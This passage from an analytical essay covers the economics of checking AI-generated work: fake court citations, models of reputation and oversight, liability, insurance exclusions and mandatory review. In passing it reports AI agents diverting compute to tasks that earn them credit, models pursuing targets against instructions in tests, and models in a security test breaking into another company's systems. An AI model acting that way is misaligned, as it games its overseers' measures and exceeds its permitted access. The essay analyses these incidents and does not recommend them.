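Opposing lawyers and courts do much of the work that an invented case creates. A federal judge in Texas, quoted in Above the Law (2025), complained that one party can create a fake brief at the click of a button, while the opponent and the court have to work through every citation. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in a New York case ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Opponents often recover far less. In a California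 case discussed in LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, the court awarded them nothing for the extra work because it held that they should have caught the errors themselves.

### Why professionals did not check

One explanation is that they underestimated the error rate. This fits Deloitte, which used AI for what it considered publishing tasks. Someone who asks for help formatting a footnote may not expect the AI to change which book it cites. It also fits some of the earlier court cases, but by 2026 few lawyers could have been unaware of the risk. The chair of an AI subcommittee certainly knew about it, as did an Alabama lawyer in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, who cited invented cases again after promising not to. People who know that AI invents cases can still believe that the brief in front of them contains no invented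 cases.

It is harder to tell whether the lawyers expected to get away with it. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counts about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. But most of those 40 million probably involved no AI, and nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed, so the chance of getting caught is unknown. Some lawyers did hope to get away with it once they knew about the error. A Colorado lawyer found the fake cases before a hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern. But how lawyers behave after finding an error is little evidence of why they had not looked for one earlier.

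The person who skips a check saves the time it would have taken, as in the model of the employee. At Deloitte, that person may have saved a day or two of tedious work while the firm paid the refund, but the released letters don't show who did the work or what happened to them. Saving time while others bear the loss can't fully explain the court filings, because many people who failed to check bore much of the loss themselves. People without lawyers, who account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's copy, risked their own cases, though they may also have known less about how to check.

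There is better evidence that people relied on someone else to check. Three days before Deloitte delivered its report, a DEWR official sent the firm a list of footnote problems, which included broken links in 11 footnotes and some faulty page numbers but no invented sources. The citation to the nonexistent book had no link, so a check for broken links would not have caught it. DEWR later wrote that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte, and someone at Deloitte could reasonably have thought that DEWR had reviewed the footnotes.

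Opposing lawyers make the same assumption about each other. Courts have begun to criticize lawyers who fail to report fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which lawyers on both sides had used AI and the judge removed them. But relying on others better explains why later readers missed an error than why the first person didn't check.

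Many of these people checked the form of the citations but not their content. DEWR's staff tested links, and the subcommittee chair removed quotation marks. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which led to the $110,204 payment, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Such checks are quick and make a document look more reliable, but they catch almost no invented content.

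The best-supported explanation is a mix of misplaced trust in the AI's work and reliance on other people's checks. The records provide much weaker evidence about whether anyone deliberately gambled on not getting caught. They also include only failures, so they can't show how many lawyers checked their citations and removed the fake ones before filing.

### Errors that nobody can look up

Invented cases in court filings come to light unusually often because the opposing lawyers gain from discrediting a filing and can search the same legal databases. If a case isn't there, they can show the judge a simple and embarrassing error. Deloitte's report had no opponent, but its invented citations came to light because it was public and Rudge knew the field.

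Invented citations can survive where nobody gains much from looking for them, even though they are just as easy to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Other errors are harder to find even for someone who is looking. Hicks distinguishes four kinds in legal work:

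| Error | What finds it |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A database that tracks later rulings |
| The argument gives up a point the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes abandon good arguments or rely on rulings that courts have set aside. Briefs with these errors can look like ordinary legal writing, and every case they cite may be real.

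Suppose that carefully reading the hypothetical brief's 20 cases takes 15 minutes per case, costs $1,500 in total, and finds every misused case. Suppose also that an opponent or judge notices a misused case only 5% of the time, and that getting caught still costs the lawyer $10,000. The expected loss from a misused case is then $500, so the lawyer would lose money by reading the cases even if every brief contained a misused one, though the client might lose the lawsuit and never learn why.

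Deloitte's report also contained material that outsiders couldn't check, including footnotes that cited interview records and documents that were not public. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to help analyze the system's code, and that analysis probably mattered more to the findings than the invented book did. There is no evidence that the analysis was wrong, but Rudge could not have checked it by searching a library catalog.

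Questions about a few invented sources led DEWR to check every reference in the report and Deloitte to revise its summary of the court case. If AI models stop inventing sources but still misread real ones, readers will lose one of the clearest signs that a document needs closer checking.

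## Two economic models of unchecked AI work across a market

A lawyer who files invented cases can lose clients as well as money. If customers leave suppliers that make mistakes, competition might lead suppliers to check AI work even without the courts. In one economic model, AI services do check their answers because they could otherwise lose customers. In another, producing work becomes so much cheaper than checking it that firms across the economy use more and more unchecked work.

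### Checking to keep a customer

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models services that buy answers from an AI model, check them and resell them. Customers can see which AI model each service chooses and what price it sets, but not how much effort it puts into checking. They find out only afterwards whether an answer was wrong, and if it was, they leave for good.

Checking effort, e, cuts the share of wrong answers from h₀ to

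h = h₀ × exp(−β × e),

where β measures how well the checking works. The detection rate is therefore 1 − exp(−β × e), which rises with effort but never reaches 1. The effort costs the service c(e) per answer.

A service that skips the check saves c(e), but its chance of an error rises by h₀ − h, and an error loses it the customer. Checking is worth the service's while if

c(e) ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × V,

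where V is the profit the service expects from a continuing customer, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. Competition pushes the price down to the lowest level at which this condition still holds. If f is the fee for the AI model, that price is

P = f + c(e) × (1 + R), where R = (1 − δ × (1 − h)) / (δ × (h₀ − h)).

The service makes a profit of c(e) × R on each answer. It checks to avoid losing that profit, so it would have no reason to check if its price only covered its costs.

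If future business has no value, δ is zero and so is the right-hand side of the condition. No service checks, because checking would cost it something without any benefit. Customers can then choose between services only by AI model and price.

When future business does matter, the amount of checking depends on the mix of customers, because services compete to offer the contract with the highest average value to customers. In the numerical example, a low-stakes customer gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, while a high-stakes customer gains 3 or loses 10. Turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 2.5 to the low-stakes customer and 13 to the high-stakes one, so customers will on average pay for more checking when more of them are high-stakes.

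The example sets δ at 0.95, β at 0.7 and the cost of effort at e²/8. A cheap AI model costs 0.05 per answer and gets 20% wrong, and a better one costs 0.30 and gets 13% wrong. The formulas give these results.

| Share of high-stakes customers | AI model | Checking effort | Answers still wrong | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cheap | 1.11 | 9.2% | 0.41 |
| 20% | Cheap | 1.31 | 8.0% | 0.50 |
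| 30% | Better | 1.04 | 6.3% | 0.67 |
| 50% | Better | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.82 |
| 90% | Better | 1.46 | 4.7% | 0.88 |

Services check more as the share of high-stakes customers rises, but only as long as they use the same AI model. When that share passes about 26%, they switch to the better model and check less, but the error rate still falls.

Customers have to pay more for effort when they can't see it. In the first row, about half of what they pay is profit that gives the service a reason not to cut its effort. If customers could see the effort, they would have to pay only its cost. They would then buy more effort, and the error rate would be 6.6% instead of 9.2%.

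Iyidogan and Ozkes write that effort levels off at about 1.97, where the error rate falls below 2%. But their own formula gives an error rate of 5.0% at that effort with the cheap model and 3.3% with the better one. With the cheap model, effort levels off when the price reaches 0.87, because low-stakes customers would gain nothing by paying more. With the better model, it levels off sooner, at about 1.46. This ceiling exists only because all customers in their analysis buy the same contract. A service that sold only to high-stakes customers would charge about 1.17 and get 3.4% of answers wrong.

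### Partial checks and unnoticed errors

The condition for checking compares the promised effort with no effort at all. But a service can also shade quality by checking less thoroughly than it promised. At a price of 0.87 with the cheap model, a customer is worth 3.41 to a service that puts in the promised effort of 1.97, and the same to one that never checks. The customer is worth 4.84 to a service that puts in an effort of 1.15. A service free to choose its effort would therefore choose 1.15, and 8.9% of its answers would be wrong instead of 5.0%.

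Customers could prevent this by paying even more, which would give the service more to lose. But thorough checking would then be so expensive that they would buy less of it. In a market where half the customers have high stakes, the error rate would be about 9%, not 5.1%. More high-stakes customers would still mean more checking, but reputation would reduce errors much less than Iyidogan and Ozkes calculate.

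They also assume that customers notice every error. If customers noticed only one in ten, at the same price of 0.87, the service would earn the most with an effort of about 0.47, and 14% of its answers would be wrong. If customers never noticed, it would not check at all, and 20% would be wrong. With one error in ten noticed, the price would have to reach 2.40 before full checking earned more than no checking, but a right answer is worth only 1 to customers with low stakes.

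Iyidogan and Ozkes predict that AI work will be checked more carefully in markets such as law and medicine. This is plausible for an invented court case, which an opponent can look up, but not for a misread case that nobody notices. Patients also have a lot at stake in the quality of their medicines, but they rarely learn that a drug was badly made.

The model understates the power of reputation in one respect, because it assumes that departing customers tell nobody and new customers know nothing about the service's record. If each departing customer took another one along, an error would cost the service twice as much. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect buyers to judge AI agents by reviews, word of mouth and benchmarks (standard performance tests), and even to have one agent interview another. They also expect buyers to worry that suppliers will tailor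 their agents to the benchmarks. Reviews can mislead buyers too, since a customer who overlooks an error may review the service favorably.

Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will sometimes use an agent that makes worse decisions than they would, because it saves so much effort. Customers would therefore knowingly accept some of the errors that reputation fails to remove, given the price.

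### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI can do more and more of the work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.) They argue that the scarce resource there is people's capacity to check the results.

Tasks in the model run from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. An agent can do task i at a cost of

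c_A = i / K,

where K stands for computing power and the knowledge available to AI. Checking the result costs

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's experience. A coding error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years. Firms use an agent when c_A is below the wage, and they can afford to check its work when c_H is below their checking budget, B.

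Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait until the outcome is known in the time t, not just the time an expert spends reading, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible until then. This makes work with slow outcomes look extremely expensive to check, even if an hour's reading would catch most of the errors.

They define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check. These two conditions divide work into four zones. In the hypothetical economy below, firms can afford to check half of all tasks, whether or not those tasks are easy to automate. The last two columns show what happens when the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply rises from 60% to 90%.

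| Zone | Agent cheaper than a person? | Checking affordable? | Tasks at 60% | Tasks at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 30% | 45% |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 30% | 45% |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 20% | 5% |

The measurability gap grows from 10 to 40 percentage points. As Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, the gap is a rough measure, because tasks that people can check but agents can't do cheaply make it smaller without making anything safer. The share of tasks that agents do without an affordable check is larger than the gap in both cases, rising from 30% to 45%. The checkable work that agents do also grows by half in this economy, so a wider gap doesn't mean that less work gets checked.

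The harm from unchecked work is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the verifiable share of that work, and τ is how closely the agents follow what people actually want, from 0 to 1. Apart from its name, this is close to an error rate multiplied by the amount of unchecked work. The errors Catalini and colleagues have in mind look like successes, such as code that passes every test but contains a security hole.

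If agents do 1,000 units of work, half of it checkable, and τ is 0.9, the harm is 50 units. If they do ten times as much work and nothing else changes, the harm is 500 units. But if τ also rises to 0.99, the harm is 50 units again. So the formula alone doesn't imply that cheap automation increases the harm.

It also has no separate term for the cost of a failure. It assumes that each unit of harm removes one unit from the economy's resources, whether the harm comes from a clumsy summary or a collapsed bridge, and that checked work does no harm. The formula is therefore a poor guide to rare disasters, which may account for most of the losses from unchecked work.

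### Why each firm leaves work unchecked

In the model, a firm chooses the checking budget that minimizes its spending on checks plus ℓ × X, where X is the amount of harm and ℓ is what the firm itself pays for each unit of it. The firm checks more if ℓ is higher or if it uses more agents, and less if the agents are more reliable. If ℓ is zero, it spends as little on checking as it can. Firms that bear a smaller share of the harm therefore check less, and the model applies this to every firm in the economy.

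Catalini and colleagues add a reason firms would check too little even if they bore all the harm from their own work. Checking produces tools, records of failures and safety knowledge that other firms can use. Suppose each of 100 firms could spend $10,000 documenting its agents' failures, and each firm's records would save every firm $500. Each firm would get back only $500 of its own $10,000, so none would spend it. If they all did, each would save $50,000 and come out $40,000 ahead.

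Customers can make this worse if they can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones, a problem buyers of generic drugs also have. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of the theory and leave the full treatment for a later version.

The answer is less clear in a rival model. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers agents that divert some of a firm's computing power to tasks that earn them credit but don't help the firm. The more they divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Firms can pay for controls, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't do what it should.

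If every firm spends more on these controls, useful output and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which weakens agents' incentive to do it and undoes part of the benefit. Firms in the model would spend slightly too much on controls if there were no shared risk, but with that risk they may spend too much or too little. Moving a little money from AI capacity to controls still makes people better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output. If Pinter is right, it is safer to say that firms buy too much AI for the checking they do than that they spend too little on controls.

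### The future supply of checkers

People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing the work themselves. In the simplest version of Catalini and colleagues' model, experience grows with the time people spend on work that agents could learn to do, T, and on simulated practice, Q, and a share d of it fades each year. It settles at

S = (T + Q) / d.

Suppose T is 0.4, Q is 0.1 and d is 10%, so that experience settles at 5. If agents take over half of this work and practice doesn't increase, experience falls to 3 in the long run, and each check becomes two-thirds more expensive. After five years, the cost of a check has risen by only about 19%, so a firm could stop hiring juniors for some time before it noticed much difference. Even a firm that foresaw the problem might not want to pay for training, because its competitors could hire the people it trained.

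Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The result assumes that agents replace junior work and that practice doesn't make up for the loss. It also depends on experts' wages. In one extension of the model, pay rises faster than experience does, so more experienced experts cost more per check. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, the opposite of the main result.

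The first assumption has some support. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work, while employment held steady or grew in those where AI assists people. Some of the jobs where people learn to check work may therefore be disappearing, but it will take years to learn whether those occupations end up with fewer good checkers.

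Experienced people can lose the skill too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the drop.

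Gan and Gan also show that an organization may let these skills decline on purpose. In their numerical example, an organization with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It therefore gives its staff no routine practice, and they catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organization with a weaker checker catches 86.8% of errors normally and 75.0% when the checker fails. With the better checker, keeping staff skilled enough to catch half the errors during any failure would raise costs by about 15%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the checker fails and how much harm the errors do.

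Some regulators require practice for this reason. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini recommends simulated practice for both junior and senior workers, with AI supplying difficult cases much faster than a job would. *Theory Slop*, a critical blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that simulations may not teach the professional norms, judgment under uncertainty and accountability that people also learn at work. Catalini and colleagues concede a different limit, that agents could do any task a simulation reproduces perfectly.

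### Whether human time limits checking

The argument assumes that the cost of checking can't fall nearly as fast as the cost of automating, because checking takes experienced people's time. This is partly a matter of definition, because Catalini and colleagues define human checking as checking what nobody can yet measure. Once a program can do a check, such as running a test on some code, they count it as ordinary automated work. Better automated checks therefore can't disprove the assumption, but they can reduce the amount of work it applies to.

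In mathematics, much of that work remains, because a specialist still has to confirm what a machine-checked proof proves. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), specialists' reading hours limit these audits, and few people have the expertise. But the article also describes a change that made the material for one audit 379 times smaller, so the time needed for each result may still fall considerably.

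Automated checks are also spreading to work that once needed an expert. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports AI checkers that reject 86% to 95% of wrong solutions to a set of mathematics problems, while a simple vote among AI judgments rejects 41% for about the same amount of computing. *VeriHarness* (2026) reports that checking an agent's work on a long task costs $1.44 to $3.92, though the check can miss errors common to all the agent's attempts. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes work that is hard to check only because nobody has built the tools, which should become easier to check as tools improve, from work that will still require professional judgment.

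Catalini and colleagues include AI checkers in their model. As computing power grows, the cost of an AI check falls toward zero, so firms will prefer it to a human one. They assume that AI checkers share so many errors with AI workers that the agents drift away from what people want much faster than they would under human checking. They call this use of AI a "tempting shortcut", in a phrase MIT Sloan quotes. AI models' errors do overlap, but a second model still catches some of the first one's mistakes, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how much faster the drift would be. If the overlap turned out to be modest, human time would no longer limit most checking.

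People can also estimate an error rate without checking every item. A random sample of 50 documents a week measures it about as precisely for a firm that handles 100,000 documents as for one that handles 1,000. Limited human time is a much bigger problem for rare and very costly errors, which small samples seldom catch.

The table separates what Catalini and colleagues derive from what they assume.

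| Claim | Basis in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The measurability gap widens | Derived, if AI gets cheaper while experience, wages and checking budgets don't change | Nobody has measured the gap |
| Firms check too little when others bear the harm | Derived | Fits several cases of poor checking, which also have other explanations |
| Automating junior work reduces the supply of checkers | Derived, if practice doesn't replace the lost work | Fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but no data on how well people check later |
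| AI checkers let through far more harmful work than people | Assumed | Models share errors, but nobody has measured the resulting harm |
| Agents drift from what people want as the gap widens | Assumed | Models have pursued targets against instructions in tests, but no test links this to the gap |

### Criticism of the theory

Clark (2026) called the paper "fun" in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research. *Theory Slop* argues that the paper's theory contradicts itself, because an AI with the abilities that Catalini and colleagues predict would not need people to check its work.

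This objection is only partly right. An agent that can find its own errors could still pursue a goal other than its user's, and someone has to answer for the result if it goes wrong. In the Farsight interview, Catalini describes the bottleneck as both checking that the work is right and taking responsibility for it. But Catalini expects machines to match human intuition in unfamiliar situations within a decade. By then, a shortage of people who can spot errors would matter less than whether anyone had good reason to trust the machines that spot them.

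The interviewer raised two other doubts. The first was that tools for helping people check AI would themselves need checking. Catalini agreed that they could add new risks, and said they should condense an agent's behavior into a few signals that a person can audit, as a cockpit does for a pilot. The second doubt was that the theory might fit software better than other work. Catalini replied that software is just the first field affected, since AI is making other kinds of work measurable too. That explains why automation would spread, but software is also easier to check because mistakes show up quickly. By the paper's formula, unchecked work should be a bigger problem in fields where mistakes take years to appear.

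*Theory Slop* also criticizes the paper for not citing Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one faulty component can ruin a whole product. The criticism is reasonable, since Catalini and colleagues call checking the weakest link in production. But their results don't depend on Kremer's mechanism, because unchecked work in their equations subtracts from the economy's resources without ruining everything else.

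The post's most practical objection is that lawyers, doctors and engineers already sign off on their work and can lose their licenses if it is bad, so leaving AI work unchecked would end their careers. This overstates the threat, since the court filings show that most of the lawyers caught paid nothing. But Catalini and colleagues do expect firms to pay for expert checks in fields where failure is expensive for the firm, such as health care, finance and defense. They expect the most unchecked work where penalties are weak and the harm is slow or spread thinly over many people, as in business strategy, where no license is at stake and a bad recommendation may take years to fail.

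## Liability, insurance and rules requiring human review

Governments can get firms to check more by making them pay for the errors they fail to catch, or by requiring human review of AI work. Jane Wu, who developed the model of scarce checking with Catalini and Hui, supports liability. She told a town hall in California that liability for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage (Wu 2026, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*). The size of that advantage depends on how often firms actually pay.

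### How much liability raises the borne share

Before a firm pays for an error, someone has to notice it, trace it to the firm and win compensation. Suppose victims notice half of a firm's errors, trace 80% of those to the firm, and recover their full loss in half of the cases they trace. If the firm loses nothing else, it bears 20% of the losses its errors cause. If a check costs $4 and finds 60% of errors, and each error causes a $100 loss, checking saves the firm money only when the error rate is above 4 / (0.2 × 0.6 × 100), or 33%. Under full liability, the break-even rate would be 6.7%.

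At any error rate between those two figures, the firm skips checks that would lower the total cost. A court could correct this by awarding five times the loss to each victim who wins, but it would need to know how many victims never sue.

Victims sometimes aren't compensated even when they notice the harm and trace it to its source. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI acknowledged it within days. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defenses and that OpenAI had not agreed. Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI.

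Liability also has less effect on firms too small to pay the damages. Suppose one software change in 10,000 causes a $2 million outage, customers can sue for all of it, and a $4 check catches 60% of the dangerous changes. For a company with $2 million in assets, each check prevents an average of $120 in losses. A company with only $50,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so each check prevents an average of only $3 in losses, less than the check costs. Requiring the small company to insure itself for the full $2 million would help, but only if the insurer lowered the premium for companies that check their changes.

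The companies that make the models bear very little of the loss, because their contracts limit it. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says its competitors offer comparable terms. If the hypothetical firm pays 50 cents per document for 1,000 documents a week, the cap is $26,000, while errors at a 6% rate cost $312,000 a year. Several vendors do, however, cover their customers against intellectual property claims.

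### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after traveling, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

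In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. The decision states the principle clearly, but it carries limited legal weight because the tribunal handles small claims and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court.

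The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means that Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Under a rule like this, a firm that does take reasonable care isn't liable for the errors its checks miss. It therefore compares the cost of the check with the whole of its expected liability, and checking pays when

p > k1 / (b × k2).

For the hypothetical firm with a borne share of 0.2, the break-even error rate falls from 33% to 20%. But the formula no longer includes the detection rate, so the firm now has a reason to carry out whatever check a court would accept as reasonable, even one that finds few errors. Rivers did not say how Air Canada should have checked its chatbot.

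Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and waited 15 months for a decision over a few hundred dollars. Most people would probably have given up. If one in 20 misled customers pursued such a claim, the airline would pay, with interest and fees, about 6% of the total that all the misled customers lost.

Even if few customers claim compensation, liability could justify checking an answer that many of them see. Suppose 1,000 people rely on one standard reply, and checking it costs $25. If a wrong reply cost each customer as much as it cost Moffatt, and one in 20 claimed, the check would pay for itself as long as more than about one reply in 1,600 was wrong. A company whose chatbot writes a new answer for each customer can't spread the cost of a check in this way. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal which kind of chatbot it used.

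### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. So a manufacturer is liable even for defects that a careful check missed, with some exceptions, such as defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

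The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from December 9. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update or other change is substantial, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

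Several provisions make it more likely that a victim gets paid. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that never measured its error rate will have little to disclose about it.

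However, the directive covers few of the losses that unchecked office work causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Moffatt's overpaid fare would not qualify, nor would the Australian government's payment for a report with invented sources. CSIS quotes law professor Andrea Bertolini as saying the new directive keeps the limitations that made the 1985 directive largely ineffective. The 1985 directive led to few cases and fewer successful claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it in July 2025.

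### How insurance changes the incentive to check

Liability insurance shifts a firm's losses to the insurer. If the premium is the same whether or not the firm checks its agent's work, the firm has no financial reason to check, a problem economists call moral hazard. A premium that rises with the rate of undetected errors restores the incentive. If the hypothetical firm is fully liable and its agent gets 10% of documents wrong, the insurer can expect to pay $10 per document when the firm doesn't check and $4 when it does. If the premium is therefore $6 lower per document when the firm checks, a $4 check saves the firm money.

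| Hypothetical arrangement | What an undetected error costs the firm | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | $100 | 6.7% |
| Full liability, fixed premium | $0 | Never checks |
| Full liability, premium follows errors | $100 | 6.7% |
| One victim in five recovers, no insurance | $20 | 33% |
| One victim in five recovers, premium follows errors | $20 | 33% |

As the last row shows, even a perfectly calculated premium only passes on the liability that already exists. An insurer has no more reason than the firm to care about errors that never lead to a claim.

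### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI losses by default because nothing in the policies excluded them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a firm's products or finished work.

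More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. But insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, which also filed, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

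AI exclusions vary between insurance policies, so a firm may hold several policies and find that none covers a particular error. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, finds that cyberattack policies still cover many AI risks, while some policies protecting directors and employers now exclude anything connected with AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

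CSIS treats the exclusions mainly as a threat to AI adoption. The exclusions also give firms more reason to check AI agents' work, because a firm without cover for a loss must bear it itself. This applies only to firms that know about the exclusion and could afford to pay a claim. With a smaller firm, the exclusion mostly means that the victim receives no compensation.

A few insurers sell AI insurance. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system exceeds that rate. Armilla covers losses from AI mistakes up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers them up to $50 million. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC combines insurance with audits and certification of agents.

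Some insurers attach conditions, such as Beazley, which requires customers to answer questions about how they govern AI. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, suggests insurers could require audits of AI models, outside certification, incident reports or limits on use. These conditions concern how a firm manages AI in general, and CSIS describes no policy that requires a customer to check a set share of its AI's output.

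### Why premiums rarely follow measured errors

An insurer has to measure undetected errors independently to charge for them. If it relied on errors reported by the insured firm's own checkers, the firm could lower its premium by checking less carefully. The AI's test scores are a poor substitute. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* compares them with weather insurance, which pays out based on readings from an independent weather station. An AI's measured error rate, by contrast, depends on who runs the test, which questions they use and which model version they test. Armilla and AIUC also evaluate the AI models they insure, so their evaluations are not independent.

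The insurer also needs to know how often errors lead to claims and how much those claims cost. Suppose one policyholder in 100 makes a claim each year. An insurer with 10,000 policies would see about 100 claims a year, so if the claims are independent, its estimate of the claim rate would have a standard error of 10% of that rate. An insurer with 100 policies would see about one claim and learn almost nothing. By the time it had enough claims, most of its customers would probably be using different models.

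Insurance claims for AI errors may not be independent, since thousands of firms use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI company that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Having many customers normally reduces a big insurer's risk, but this doesn't help much if one faulty update can affect them all.

CSIS illustrates the range of losses with the C$812 Air Canada paid, the $25 million the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are different kinds of event, so the range exaggerates how unpredictable the cost of any one kind is. Better data may come fairly soon. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, reports a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals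 said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

Firms also want to insure failures that insurers would struggle to measure. A Geneva Association survey of corporate insurance buyers found that severe failures made firms want more cover, but frequent minor ones didn't necessarily do so. Small samples seldom catch rare failures, so an insurer would have to base the premium for those on whether the firm checks its work rather than on how many errors remain.

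Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking little about their customers' security. An insurer that demands expensive checks can lose the customer to one that doesn't. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent organizations to verify firms' controls. These would address the shortage of data and the conflict of interest, but they wouldn't stop insurers from competing by requiring fewer checks.

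### The case for and against mandatory human review

A rule that requires human review applies before harm occurs, to small firms as well as large ones, and doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error and suing. It can also protect careful firms from competitors who save money by not checking. Such competition drove down quality control in the hypothetical market for generic drugs.

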